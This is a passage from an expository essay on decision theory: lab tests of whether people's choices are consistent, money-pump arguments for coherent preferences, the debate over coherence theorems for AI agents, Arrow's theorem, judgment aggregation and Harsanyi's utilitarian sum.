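Choi and colleagues also found that a score one standard deviation higher on the index was associated with 15 to 19 per cent more household wealth, even after they accounted for income, education and several other differences between households. They suggest that the index measures a decision-making ability that also matters outside the laboratory. The link is a reason to think that the inconsistencies are more than accidental clicks, though the experiment can't show that consistency makes people richer.

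Someone can score high and still choose badly. A person who always puts every point in the blue account scores 1, even if she takes 50 blue points when she could have had 100 red ones. Since the accounts are equally likely to count, she gives up an even chance of 100 points for an even chance of 50. To catch such choices, Choi and colleagues added a mirror image of each participant's choices, with the accounts swapped, and recalculated the index. The average fell from 0.881 to 0.733.

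We also can't use the index to judge whether people maximise expected utility, because it doesn't test independence. Someone who made the Allais choices could still score 1. A high score doesn't favour utility over prediction either, since any fixed ranking that always puts more points above fewer would produce a high score.

Many participants' choices suggested a special attraction to putting equal numbers of points in both accounts, which guarantees the payout. This bears on the prediction model, because minimising KL divergence gives a reason to avoid that division. If we treat each amount of money as a separate outcome, a guaranteed payout has an entropy of 0 and any unequal division has an entropy of 0.69. The formula favours higher entropy, but people seem to want certainty here, as in the Allais choices.

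### Whether people regard violations as mistakes

Someone who violates an axiom may reject it, or may accept it but not have noticed what it requires. To tell these apart, Nielsen and Rehbeck first asked their 110 participants which rules they wanted their choices to follow. The rules included transitivity, independence and four others, and the researchers illustrated them with coloured circles that stood for lotteries. If the question about transitivity counted for payment, a participant who had accepted the rule and chose A over B and B over C would automatically get A rather than C, while one who had rejected it would choose between A and C herself.

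Participants accepted each axiom about 85 per cent of the time. They accepted its opposite (such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, you get C over A") only about 10 per cent of the time, so they weren't just agreeing to anything that looked like a rule. But accepting an axiom didn't make them more likely to obey it. They violated accepted axioms 30 per cent of the time and rejected axioms 24 per cent of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant.

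Nielsen and Rehbeck then showed people where their choices conflicted with rules they had accepted. For example, someone might have accepted the rule that taking away a lottery she didn't choose shouldn't change her choice. She had picked a 20 per cent chance of $10 over a 40 per cent chance of $6 and a 20 per cent chance of $7, but had picked the 40 per cent chance of $6 when the $7 lottery wasn't offered. She could change either choice, withdraw her acceptance of the rule, do both, or leave everything as it was.

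When participants' choices conflicted with an axiom they had accepted, they changed their choices in 47 per cent of cases, gave up the axiom in 13 per cent, and left the conflict in place in 37 per cent. Nielsen and Rehbeck count the changed choices as mistakes by the participants' own standards, which is more convincing than an economist's claim that other people have made mistakes. The people who left conflicts in place are hard to interpret, because they may not have understood the conflict or may not have cared about it.

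The results also varied widely between axioms, which the average doesn't show. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the same data and compared each axiom with its opposite, to see whether people revised their choices because they endorsed the axiom or just because someone had pointed out a conflict. They found a clear difference between axiom and opposite for transitivity and for the rule about removing an unchosen lottery, but none for independence or the other three axioms. Nielsen and Rehbeck's own online experiment, which tested only independence, had also found no difference. Participants changed their choices to fit the axiom in 31 per cent of conflicts, and to fit its opposite just as often.

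Bayle and colleagues then ran a new online experiment with 451 people on removing an unchosen lottery. It confirmed the original findings for this rule, but with smaller effects. The researchers suggest that people may not recognise violations of independence even when shown them, because the axiom involves mixtures of lotteries, which are harder to think about.

People may also understand independence but reject it once they see what it requires. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) contrasts Nielsen and Rehbeck's approach, which introduces axioms in abstract terms, with that of Humphrey and Kruse, who confront participants directly. According to Bayle and colleagues, Humphrey and Kruse found in 2024 that people kept violating independence after hearing Savage's arguments for it, as Slovic and Tversky had reported in 1974. Someone might accept independence when it is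 presented abstractly with coloured circles and still prefer the certain $2,400.

These findings support transitivity as a standard people hold themselves to, but they give much less support to independence, the axiom that expected utility requires and minimising KL divergence violates. In the Allais choices, people violate independence in a direction the KL rule can't reproduce, so those choices aren't evidence for the rule.

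### Narrow and broad choices

Kulveit expects people to look more consistent when a choice involves only a narrow domain, such as money, than when it also involves free time and friendship. None of these experiments tests this directly, but two give some idea of what a test might find.

In the experiment by Choi and colleagues, participants only divided points between two accounts that both paid in euros. Most still had at least one conflict among their choices, so even a domain this narrow does not make people fully consistent. They might have been less consistent in a broader one.

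Regenwetter and colleagues gave students three sets of gambles. Two sets paid in cash, and the third offered gift certificates for sandwiches, film rentals, coffee, paperbacks and music. For each set, they counted how often a student's choices among three gambles formed a circle (A over B, B over C, but C over A), out of 200 opportunities. Random choices would produce about 50 circles. The students averaged about 22 and 23 for the two cash sets but only about 5 for the gift certificates. By this rough comparison, their choices were more consistent when the prizes were different kinds of thing.

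A simple version of Kulveit's prediction would suggest the opposite. But the cash gambles were deliberately hard to tell apart, whereas someone who loved films and disliked coffee could choose between the certificates without thinking about the odds. People whose preferences change can also choose in a circle without having circular preferences, as Anna's bus journeys show. And choices involving sandwiches and paperbacks may not create the conflict between parts of a person that Kulveit has in mind.

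A fairer test would have the same people make equally difficult choices in both kinds of domain. Anna could divide £50 between two savings accounts in some rounds, and divide her week between paid overtime, evenings with friends and rest in others. The rates of exchange would change from round to round. If Kulveit is right, Anna's efficiency index should be lower for the weeks than for the savings. Experimenters would have to compare each score with how random choosers score on the same options, because some sets of options make conflicts more likely than others.

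## Whether a rational agent must have coherent preferences

When Nielsen and Rehbeck showed people that their choices conflicted with transitivity, many changed their choices. This is evidence about which rules people accept, but people can accept a bad rule or ignore a good one. Philosophers who think that rationality requires coherence usually argue for this view by showing what an incoherent person could lose. Their main argument uses the *money pump*, a series of trades that a person finds acceptable one at a time but that together leave her with less than she started with.

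### Paying to go round in a circle

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, imagines an academic in 1955 whose dean can offer her three posts. She prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to an assistant professorship at $6,000, because the extra prestige is worth the small loss in pay. For the same reason, she prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to the associate professorship. But she prefers the assistant professorship to the full professorship, because the difference in pay is large.

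She starts with the contract for the full professorship. She pays the dean $20 to exchange it for the assistant post, another $20 to exchange that for the associate post, and a third $20 to get the full professorship back. She now has the contract she started with and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the same trades.

The popular version of the argument comes from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. In his *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), someone with circular preferences over pizza toppings pays a penny to swap mushroom for pineapple, then swaps pineapple for onion and onion for mushroom for free. Yudkowsky calls this a *dominated strategy* because keeping the first slice would have been strictly better.

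He applies the same idea to trade-offs. Robert, a hospital administrator, has a fixed budget and cares only about saving as many lives as possible. If he pays $1,000,000 for a transplant that saves one life and turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that saves three, he could have saved two more lives and had $900,000 left over. If no such swap would improve his spending, it fits some consistent price for a life. Robert need not have any price in mind, and several may fit. If he takes every option below $500,000 a life and rejects every option above $600,000, a price of $510,000 fits as well as one of $590,000. The result is only approximate when single options are large compared with the budget.

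Few people ever meet someone who would run a money pump on them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite an argument by Laibson and Yariv that competitive markets eliminate traders who would do so. Gustafsson thinks this is irrelevant, because whether a person's preferences are rational shouldn't depend on whom that person happens to meet. He claims that circular preferences are faulty even if they never cost anyone money.

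### Seeing the trades coming

Anna's preferences can be circular too, as when she prefers running to swimming, swimming to television, and television to running. Suppose she has a run planned. A friend will offer her television for the run, then swimming for television, and finally the run back for swimming and £1. If she treats each offer as the last she will get, she accepts all three and loses £1.

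If she knows the offers in advance, she can use backward induction. She would accept the third offer, so accepting the second would leave her with a run and £1 less. She prefers television to that, so she takes television at the first offer, refuses the second, and pays nothing.

Gustafsson agrees that foresight defeats this pump, so he designed one that exploits foresight. The friend now makes up to three offers, and stops as soon as Anna accepts one:

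1. Keep the run, but pay £1.
2. Swap the run for swimming.
3. Swap the run for television.

At the third offer, she would choose television. So at the second, she is in effect choosing between swimming and television, and she would choose swimming. At the first, she is in effect choosing between swimming and a run that costs £1, and she pays as long as she prefers running to swimming by more than £1. She could have run for free if she had refused every offer.

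Critics of backward induction object that it often requires someone to trust herself to choose rationally after she has already done something irrational. This money pump doesn't need that assumption. Suppose Anna could reach the third offer without making a mistake. She could then trust herself to choose rationally there, which would make refusing the second offer a mistake. But she reaches the third offer only by refusing the second, so she can't reach it without making a mistake. The same reasoning, one step earlier, shows that refusing the first offer is a mistake too. Anna's payment is sensible given her preferences. Gustafsson blames the preferences, because they prevent her from carrying out the better plan.

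Another objection is that money-pump arguments would make even ordinary preferences irrational. Suppose someone is offered an endless series of trades, each of which adds a little money, but must give everything back and pay a penalty if she accepts them all. Even if her preferences are ordinary, she seems to have reason to accept each trade. Gustafsson replies that rationality can't require her to accept them all, because she would then foresee the penalty and refuse the first. He concedes that she will still pass up some money whatever she does. On his account, therefore, people show irrationality by paying for something they could have kept, not merely by passing up a sure gain. By that standard, Wentworth's committee is not irrational merely for rejecting two offers that would together have helped both its members.

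### Sticking to a plan

Anna could also decide at the start to refuse every offer and then stick to that decision, which is called *resolute choice*. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* makes the related objection that someone who can look at the whole sequence of choices has an obvious way to avoid the loss.

Gustafsson asks what happens when the third offer arrives and Anna, who planned to run, would rather watch television. She might run anyway, but then she is choosing against a preference that already takes account of everything she cares about. Or making the plan might have changed her preference, so that she now wants to run. She then escaped by giving up her circular preferences, which is what the argument said she should do. If making the plan left her unable to watch television, she had an option to bind herself in advance, which the original case didn't include.

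The most natural reply is that Anna cares about keeping to her plans, so running as planned is better for her than just running. Gustafsson answers that having made a plan is no reason to follow it once the reasons for making it are gone. He bases this on what he calls *Decision-Tree Separability*, the principle that whether a choice is rational depends only on what can still happen from that point on, so anything Anna could have had earlier is irrelevant.

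Separability leaves more room for willpower than it seems to. In Ainslie's account, Anna goes running because tonight's choice sets a precedent for the next three evenings. That reason concerns only the future, so it is compatible with separability. Under separability, an agent can still keep to a plan unless doing so brings no further benefit. At the friend's third offer it brings none, so resolute choice is a weak defence of circular preferences.

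### Gaps in a ranking

The pump for incomplete preferences doesn't require circular preferences. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, imagines someone who neither prefers a Fabergé egg to her long-lost wedding album nor prefers the album to the egg. She isn't indifferent either, because adding a dollar to the egg wouldn't make her prefer it to the album. If she has the egg, she may trade it for the album and then trade the album for the egg minus a dollar, which leaves her a dollar worse off. Thornley credits this pump to the philosopher Ruth Chang.

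It is weaker than the pump for cycles, because nothing in her preferences requires her to make either trade. Gustafsson therefore built a version that leaves her no choice. She has the egg, and again the offers stop when she accepts one:

1. Keep the egg and pay $1.
2. Keep the egg and pay $2.
3. Swap the egg for the album.
4. Swap the egg for the album and pay $1.

He adds a rule of caution that she shouldn't go on if doing so could leave her with something worse than what she can have now and couldn't leave her with anything better. At the fourth offer, she might choose the egg or the album minus $1. At the third, she should therefore take the album, since going on risks getting the album minus $1. At the second, she might pay the $2 or go on and get the album. At the first, then, going on risks a loss of $2 and can't get her anything she prefers to the egg minus $1, so she pays $1 for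 an egg she could have kept for free.

Thornley proposes that the agent never choose an option worse than one she has already turned down. If she has refused to pay $1, she won't pay $2, and if she has refused the album, she won't take the album minus $1. She ends up with either the egg or the album and pays nothing.

He also proves that this policy never makes her act against her preferences, as long as her strict preferences are transitive, she knows which trades are coming, and she can reason backwards. She goes on only if at least one later outcome isn't worse than what she is giving up. Suppose the policy rules out one outcome and leaves another that she likes even less. By transitivity, both would be worse than what she gave up, so she wouldn't have gone on.

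The policy conflicts with Decision-Tree Separability, since it lets options that are no longer available affect the choice. Gustafsson asks what would be irrational about taking the album minus $1 at the fourth offer, when the free album is gone. Possibly nothing would be irrational about it. But unlike the resolute Anna with circular preferences, someone who follows this policy never does anything she would prefer not to do, because she only breaks ties that her preferences leave open. Gustafsson also holds that the rule of caution applies even if she is certain how she will break those ties. That is the hardest part of his argument to accept, because she would have to pay $1 to avoid a loss she knows she won't suffer.

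This dispute matters because Gustafsson's arguments for full transitivity, for continuity, and for the version of independence that expected utility needs all assume completeness. His argument against cycles doesn't, and neither does his argument for a weaker version of independence, which forbids preferring A to B while also preferring a mixture containing B to the same mixture with A in its place.

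Even if completeness were settled, continuity would be the least secure axiom. Someone who would not accept any risk of sudden death to get a second chocolate bar will pay a fixed fee to remove a risk of death, however small. Gustafsson calls this "almost" a money pump because the exploiter has to give up something, though the amount can be as small as the exploiter likes. He accepts that the principle that this violates may be less plausible than the one behind his other money pumps.

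### Whether there are coherence theorems

Thornley's title disputes a claim common among people who work on AI safety, that certain theorems prove an agent will be liable to follow dominated strategies unless we can represent it as maximising expected utility. Those who make this claim infer that advanced AI systems will maximise expected utility. Thornley checked the theorems they cite and found none that states the claim about dominated strategies.

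The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker and Jeffrey derive utility functions from axioms about preferences, but they don't show that an agent who violates the axioms will suffer losses. *Dutch book* arguments do concern losses, since a bettor can exploit an agent with inconsistent probabilities, as a trader would in Ngo's market. However, they restrict only beliefs. The complete class theorem comes closest to linking incoherent preferences to losses, because it states that a policy avoids being dominated only if it maximises expected utility for some probability distribution. But it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

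The AI researcher Rohin Shah replied with a theorem. Suppose Anna would pay £1 to switch from television to swimming and £2 to switch from swimming to running. If nobody can drain her money through repeated switches, someone would have to pay her to switch from running back to television. Thornley accepted the theorem but pointed out that it rules out only cycles, which falls far short of showing that she maximises expected utility. Shah had noted that the theorem assumes completeness, because it gives her a price for every switch.

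By the end of the exchange, Shah and Thornley agreed about the mathematics. Shah accepted that no theorem met Thornley's definition, but he found the definition strange because every theorem has assumptions and English summaries always omit some of them. They still disagreed about whether earlier writers had made a serious mistake. For anyone deciding whether to be coherent, the omitted assumption matters more than who was at fault, because avoiding losses leads to expected utility only if something else establishes that preferences are complete.

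### A utility function for every history

Shah had earlier objected that any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence, because the agent could have a utility function that rates that exact history above every other. This objection, which AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains, would apply even if all four axioms were secure. Grace (2021) restates it with a creature that just twitches on the ground. The creature maximises utility perfectly if its utility is 1 when it makes exactly those twitches.

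The academic in the dean's office could be coherent in the same way. If she most wants to hand over $20 three times and get her first contract back, she has lost nothing she cares about. The $60 counts as a loss only if we assume that she cares about her post and her money but not about the order of the trades.

Money-pump arguments therefore need a rule about what can count as a difference between outcomes. Gustafsson treats two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them. He thinks it is irrational to care, for its own sake, about having been money-pumped, so "a run that cost £1" and "a run that cost £1 when I could have had it free" are the same outcome. Under this rule, circular preferences violate an axiom. But the rule relies on a judgement about what it is reasonable to care about, and that judgement can't come from the axioms.

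*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* concedes Shah's point but defends the narrower claim that if it is a good idea to model something as maximising expected utility, its behaviour will seem goal-directed. The qualification helps because it excludes cases like the twitching creature, whose utility function is just a record of its twitches and can't be used to predict the next one. By contrast, the utilities of 1, 0.6 and 0 for Anna's evenings fit on one line and can be used to predict what she will do when the forecast changes.

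### Paying to draw again

Minimising KL divergence violates even the weaker version of independence, so money-pump arguments should apply to active inference. Gustafsson doesn't discuss active inference, and neither did the economist Mark Machina, who replied to such arguments in the 1980s.

Anna's preference distribution gives 0.8 to running and 0.2 to television, and she prefers drawing a card from a matching pack to running for certain. If she is willing to pay £1 for a draw and her card is marked "run", she is back to the certain run she paid to exchange. If she then evaluates her options afresh, she pays again. If the card is marked "watch television", she has even more reason to pay. After ten draws she is £10 poorer, and her last card had the same 80 per cent chance of being marked "run" as her first.

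Foresight limits how much Anna loses. If she knows there will be exactly ten offers, she also knows she will accept the tenth whatever she is holding, so the first nine draws would gain her nothing and she pays only once. But she is still vulnerable to Gustafsson's pump for independence. Suppose she already has a free draw, and a friend plans to offer her a run instead if the card is marked "watch television". Anna knows she would accept, because she prefers running to television. That would make a run certain, and she likes a certain run less than the draw. She therefore pays her friend £1 not to make the offer, although she could have kept the draw for nothing by turning the offer down.

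Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, argued that people who violate independence can still choose consistently over time. As *Nash Equilibrium with Non-Expected Utility* summarises his argument, a person's later preferences should take account of the risks she has already borne, so that her later choices always match her plan. In his best-known example, a mother has one treat and two children, and would rather toss a coin than give it to either. Her son loses the toss and asks for another, pointing out that she still prefers a toss to giving the treat to his sister. She can refuse because he has already had his chance.

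If Anna reasons like the mother, she judges each choice as part of the whole gamble, including the card she didn't draw.

| What Anna does after her first draw | Overall chance of running | KL divergence from p\* |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the card | 80% | 0 |
| Draws again only if it is marked "run" | 64% | 0.069 |
| Draws again only if it is marked "watch television" | 96% | 0.111 |
| Runs whatever the card | 100% | 0.223 |

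The best of these options is to follow the first card. Drawing again in every case would also give an 80 per cent chance of running, but it would cost another £1. So she never pays for a second draw and has no reason to pay her friend to keep quiet.

The drawback is that Anna's preferences now depend on things that didn't happen. She would rather watch television than run when she holds a television card, although she would run on an evening without cards. This violates Decision-Tree Separability. In the mother's case, fairness explains why the lost chance still matters, but no one is owed fairness when Anna plans her own evening. She would also need to decide how far back to count, for example whether yesterday's draw is part of tonight's gamble. The formula for expected free energy scores only predicted results, so an agent that recalculates it after every card ignores what didn't happen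 and keeps paying.

### Whether there is reason to be coherent

A money pump gives Anna, at most, a reason to avoid losing money. Philosophers separately debate whether she has any reason to be coherent for its own sake, and much of that debate is about beliefs and intentions rather than preferences.

In *Why Be Rational?* (2005), Niko Kolodny argued that there may be no reason to be coherent for its own sake. Suppose Anna believes she ought to see a doctor about her knee but doesn't intend to go. She could become coherent by deciding to go or by dropping the belief. If the knee is badly injured, dropping the belief would do her no good, and her reason to go is the injury. Kolodny thinks coherence only seems to have authority, because someone who believes she has decisive reason to do something will feel that she ought to do it.

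John Broome holds that rationality imposes requirements on combinations of attitudes. For example, it requires someone not to believe that she ought to go while failing to intend to go, but she can meet this requirement either by dropping the belief or by forming the intention. In *Rationality Through Reasoning* (2013), he says he believes that we have reason to meet such requirements, but admits that he can't prove it.

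On Kolodny's approach, circular preferences can still be mistaken. If running is better for Anna than swimming, and swimming is better than television, then running is better than television, provided that "better than" is transitive. Her preference for television over running is then a mistake about what is good for her, whether or not there is a dean. This explanation doesn't show that preferences must be complete. If her reasons don't determine a ranking of two options, she makes no mistake by leaving them unranked.

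### Values without a common measure

Joseph Raz thought that reasons often leave options unranked. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) he considers someone choosing between a career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If they were equally good, raising the lawyer's salary slightly would make the legal career better, but a small raise wouldn't do that, so they aren't equally good either. This is known as the *small-improvement argument*, and it has the same form as the example of the egg and the album.

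One reply is that one career is in fact better and the person doesn't know which. This is plausible for careers, since nobody can foresee how they will turn out, but less so for simple tastes, such as whether she prefers coffee to tea. Broome suggests that "better than" is vague, so that it is neither true nor false that the legal career is better. Chang concludes that there is a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good, which she calls being *on a par*. On her view the person can compare the careers, but no single scale would represent the comparison. Only the first reply implies that there is a complete ranking to discover.

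Raz also believed that some people have good reason not to compare, because someone who would name a price for a friendship doesn't understand what friendship is. Yudkowsky cites an experiment from 2000 in which most participants became angry at a hospital administrator for even considering whether to spend $1,000,000 on a child's liver transplant. He objects that refusing to compare may lead to more deaths, since the money could save other children.

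He is right about the hospital, where lives are at stake on both sides, but law and music have no such shared unit. The argument about Robert shows at most that someone who wastes neither value will behave as if she had an exchange rate between them. It doesn't show that she had that rate before she chose, or that another rate would have been worse.

Gustafsson answers a different objection, that nobody could form an opinion about every pair of options. He takes a preference to be a disposition to rank two options if one compared them. Similarly, a calculator can work out the sum of any two numbers without storing every sum. On this account, completeness demands less memory, but the account doesn't help the law student who has compared her two careers for months and still can't rank them.

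### Expected utility as a standard

Thornley takes no position on whether rationality requires the axioms, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think his policy, and a formal version Petersen published in 2023, should make us doubt Decision-Tree Separability. If someone can avoid every loss by remembering what she turned down, a principle that forbids using that memory needs more support than its initial plausibility.

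They also object that maximising expected utility is often too hard to compute. If the value of each evening depended on all the others, Anna would have to compare more than a billion schedules to plan a month of evenings, each spent running or watching television. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, Camara proved in 2022 that agents can calculate coherent choices in a reasonable time for some simple classes of utility function, but not for a large class of others. With those others, an agent can approximately maximise its real utility function only by violating the axioms. Bales has similarly argued that behaving as a utility maximiser can have significant drawbacks and only limited benefits.

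Yudkowsky also accepts that perfect coherence is usually impossible to compute. A defender can treat it as an ideal to approximate, just as people try to have true beliefs without expecting all of them to be true. But becoming more coherent is not always an improvement, since even someone with a perfect score on Afriat's efficiency index can choose badly. If Anna has an hour, she may make better choices by finding out whether her knee has healed than by removing conflicts from her preferences.

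Their deepest criticism is that expected utility theory doesn't help people choose their ultimate preferences. It can't help someone decide how much animals' lives matter, or when a democracy may give up some equality for efficiency. Yudkowsky agrees that coherence leaves such questions open. The criticism is therefore an objection to treating the theory as the whole of rationality, and the axioms could still be correct within their scope. If Anna discovers that her preferences among running, swimming and television are circular, she could fix this by adopting any of six strict rankings. To pick one, she has to think about her knee, the cost of the pool and how much she likes being warm.

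## Whether the values of a group can be made coherent

If Anna's preferences form a circle, she can think about her knee and the cost of the pool until she settles on a ranking. Her two flatmates can do the same, but the preferences of the three as a group may still form a circle.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Running | Television | Cards |
| Ben | Television | Cards | Running |
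| Chloe | Cards | Running | Television |

With these rankings, as in their earlier vote, the majority prefers running to television, television to cards, and cards to running. The Marquis de Condorcet described this pattern in 1785. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) points out, the group has no best option, although each voter does, because for every option there is another that a majority prefers.

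The circle lets whoever sets the order of the votes choose the result. If the flatmates vote on running against television and then put the winner against cards, they play cards. If they start with television against cards, they go running, and if they start with cards against running, they watch television.

### Arrow's theorem

Majority voting is only one procedure, so the flatmates might hope to find a better one. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow approached the problem from the other end, by listing conditions that a good procedure should meet and asking which procedures meet them. In their modern form, there are five:

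- *Unrestricted domain*: the procedure works whatever rankings people have.
- *Social ordering*: it always produces a complete and transitive ranking, possibly with ties.
- *Weak Pareto*: if everyone prefers A to B, so does the group.
- *Non-dictatorship*: there is no one whose strict preferences the group adopts whatever the others want.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: if no one changes how they rank A against B, the group doesn't either. Despite its name, this is a different condition from the independence axiom for lotteries.

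Arrow proved that with three or more options, no procedure meets all five. Majority voting meets every condition except social ordering.

The flatmates' rankings show how a dictator emerges from the other four conditions. Suppose Anna and Ben get their way whenever they agree. Both prefer television to cards, so the group does too. If the group also ranks running above cards, it sides with Anna against both the others. If it doesn't, transitivity puts television above running, and the group sides with Ben against both the others. Because irrelevant alternatives don't count, whoever prevails will prevail again whenever the three divide the same way over those two options.

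Suppose Anna prevails on running over cards. On another evening, she ranks television first, running second and cards third, while Ben and Chloe both rank running last. Everyone prefers television to running, and the group ranks running above cards because Anna does, so it must also rank television above cards. It must do so even if Ben and Chloe both prefer cards to television, so Anna also prevails on television over cards. Repeating the argument shows that she prevails on every pair. If Anna and Ben don't always get their way when they agree, a similar argument shows that Chloe is the dictator.

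### Which condition to give up

Independence of irrelevant alternatives is the condition with the least support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it surprising how little anyone has said to justify it. *Borda counting* doesn't satisfy it. With three options, each person gives two points to their first choice, one to their second and none to their third. If Anna and Chloe rank running above television above cards, and Ben ranks television above running above cards, running beats television by five points to four. If Ben then moves running below cards, running and television tie on four points, although nobody has changed which of the two they prefer.

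Whether this is a fault depends on why Ben moved it. If he really dislikes running that much, the group learns something useful from his ranking of cards. Gerry Mackie makes a similar point about the 2000 American presidential election. Arrow's condition forbids using voters' opinions of Ralph Nader to rank Al Gore against George W. Bush, although Nader was on the ballot. But Ben may be lying about his preferences to help television. The political scientist Iain McLean defends the condition because procedures without it are easy to manipulate.

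Unrestricted domain is unnecessary if people's rankings have enough structure. Suppose the flatmates have agreed to run and are choosing a distance. Anna prefers 10 kilometres to 6 and 6 to 3, Ben prefers 3 to 6 and 6 to 10, and Chloe prefers 6 to 10 and 10 to 3. Each has a favourite distance and likes the others less the further they are from it in a given direction, so their preferences are *single-peaked*. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that with an odd number of such voters, majority voting always gives a ranking without cycles. The middle voter's favourite comes top, which here is Chloe's choice of 6 kilometres.

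Running, television and cards don't fit on a line like this. When preferences over three options are single-peaked, nobody ranks the middle option last, but each of the three evenings comes last for somebody. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites evidence from 2013 that deliberation may bring people's rankings closer to this structure. People need to agree only on what the choice is between, not on which option is best. A group with deep disagreements may not reach that agreement.

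In 1954 the economist James Buchanan questioned the idea of a social ordering itself, criticising Arrow for expecting groups to have a property that belongs to individual choice. Arrow later answered that a transitive ranking stops the result from depending on the path taken to it, so nobody could control the flatmates' decision by setting the order of their votes. Allan Gibbard showed that even if only the group's strict preferences must be transitive, and not its indifference, every procedure that meets Arrow's other conditions gives each member of some set of people a veto. Wentworth's committee of subagents similarly gave every member a veto, and it often stayed with whatever it already had.

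Few people want to give up the other two conditions, weak Pareto and non-dictatorship. Arrow thought that only someone committed to "systematically denying people whatever they want" could object to weak Pareto. But Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that, with an unrestricted domain, weak Pareto conflicts with letting each person decide certain private matters for themselves. A dictator in Arrow's sense need not have any power. In a committee of three, someone who always adopts the opinion of the person sitting next to him will be on the winning side of every vote. With an unrestricted domain, though, the dictator wins even when everyone else disagrees with him.

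### When the reasons don't support the decision

A group's beliefs can also be inconsistent even if each member's beliefs are consistent. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) discusses a court that must find a defendant liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it.

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
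| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge reasons correctly, but a majority accepts each of the two premises and a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. This matters for a group's values because groups often have to justify what they do. A political party might vote in January to cut taxes, in June to spend more on defence, and in September against cutting anything else.

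List and Pettit proved a separate theorem because Arrow's doesn't apply straightforwardly to connected judgements, as a later paper with the same title, *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2004), explains. Their theorem concerns any procedure that takes any consistent, complete set of judgements from each member and treats all members alike and all propositions alike. Treating propositions alike, which they call *systematicity*, means that if exactly the same people accept two propositions, the group must accept both or neither. No such procedure always produces group judgements that are complete, consistent and include everything that follows from them.

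The court can avoid the inconsistency by voting only on the premises and deriving the conclusion, which gives up systematicity and makes the defendant liable. But List and Pettit describe three workers deciding whether to forgo a pay rise to fund a safety measure. Majorities agree that the danger is serious, that the measure would work and that the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker rejects a different one of these claims, so all three oppose the sacrifice, yet voting on the premises would impose it on them. People may also disagree about which propositions are the premises.

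A group can also avoid inconsistency by accepting a proposition only if a large enough majority supports it. With k propositions, the majority must exceed (k − 1)/k. Fewer than one person in k then rejects each accepted proposition, so at least one person accepts all of them. Since that person's views are consistent, the group's are too. The drawback is that the group may leave propositions undecided. The court has three propositions, so it needs more than two thirds of its judges, which means all three, and it would reach no verdict on any of the propositions.

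List and Pettit also consider letting one person decide, and encouraging members' views to converge. If we can line the members up so that, for each proposition, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it, majority voting gives the middle person's judgements, provided the number of members is odd. This closely resembles Black's result about distances.

### Adding up utilities

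Arrow's procedures use only people's rankings, because he thought it seemed to make no sense to add one person's utility to another's. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, derived a sum from assumptions about lotteries. Suppose that

- each person's preferences over lotteries satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms,
- the group's preferences satisfy them too, and
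- whenever every member is indifferent between two lotteries, the group is as well.

Then the group's utility function must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities, plus a constant. If the group also prefers a lottery that is better for someone and worse for nobody, the weights can all be positive.

The group's utility must be a weighted sum because of how expected utilities average. By the third assumption, the group's utility for a lottery is a function, f, of only the members' expected utilities for it. If a fair coin decides between two lotteries, X and Y, Anna's expected utility for the toss is halfway between her utilities for X and Y, and so is Ben's. The group also obeys the axioms, so its expected utility must be halfway too. This means that f of an average is the average of f, and the same holds for any other odds. Only a weighted sum plus a constant has this property.

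A group that values outcomes by multiplying its members' utilities violates the axioms. If Anna gets a prize, her utility is 1 and Ben's is 0, so the product is 0. It is also 0 if Ben gets the prize. A coin toss for the prize gives each of them an expected utility of 0.5, so the product is 0.25. But a group that obeys the axioms must value the toss at the average of the values of its two results, which is 0.

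Adding utilities can remove the flatmates' circle because it takes account of how much each option matters to each person. Suppose each person's first choice has a utility of 1 and their last choice 0. Anna and Ben give their second choices 0.5, but Chloe likes running almost as much as cards and gives it 0.9. The totals are 1.9 for running and 1.5 each for television and cards, so they go running. But if we double Ben's utilities, which still represent the same preferences, television wins with 2.5. The theorem shows that some set of weights exists, but we still have to compare Ben's gains with Anna's to choose them. *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism* notes that counting everyone equally takes an extra assumption, though Harsanyi didn't think he needed one.

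Sen's deeper objection was that von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities represent people's choices between lotteries, and adding them up is utilitarian only if they also measure how well off people are. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) defend the utilitarian reading. They start with a ranking of riskless options by the sum of people's utilities and assume that it extends to lotteries in a way that meets Harsanyi's conditions. They then show that any observer who meets those conditions must rank options by a weighted sum of those same utilities. This is a substantial defence for anyone who believes that people have utilities apart from risk, but Arrow, who called numerical utility under certainty meaningless, would not have accepted their starting point.

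Harsanyi's conclusion is hard to reject because its assumptions seem modest. A group that doesn't maximise a weighted sum of its members' utilities either violates one of the axioms or prefers one option to another when all its members rank them as equal. Critics have mostly argued about how the conclusion treats fairness.

### Cake and coin tosses

In arguing for coalitional agency, Ngo objects that maximizing a weighted sum of utilities is a bad way to share a cake. Suppose Anna and Ben each have a utility equal to the share they get, and Anna gets x. If her weight is 2 and Ben's is 1, the total is 2x + (1 − x) = 1 + x, which is highest when she gets the whole cake. If both weights are 1, the total is always 1, so the group is indifferent to how they divide the cake, and no other weights would make it prefer an equal split.

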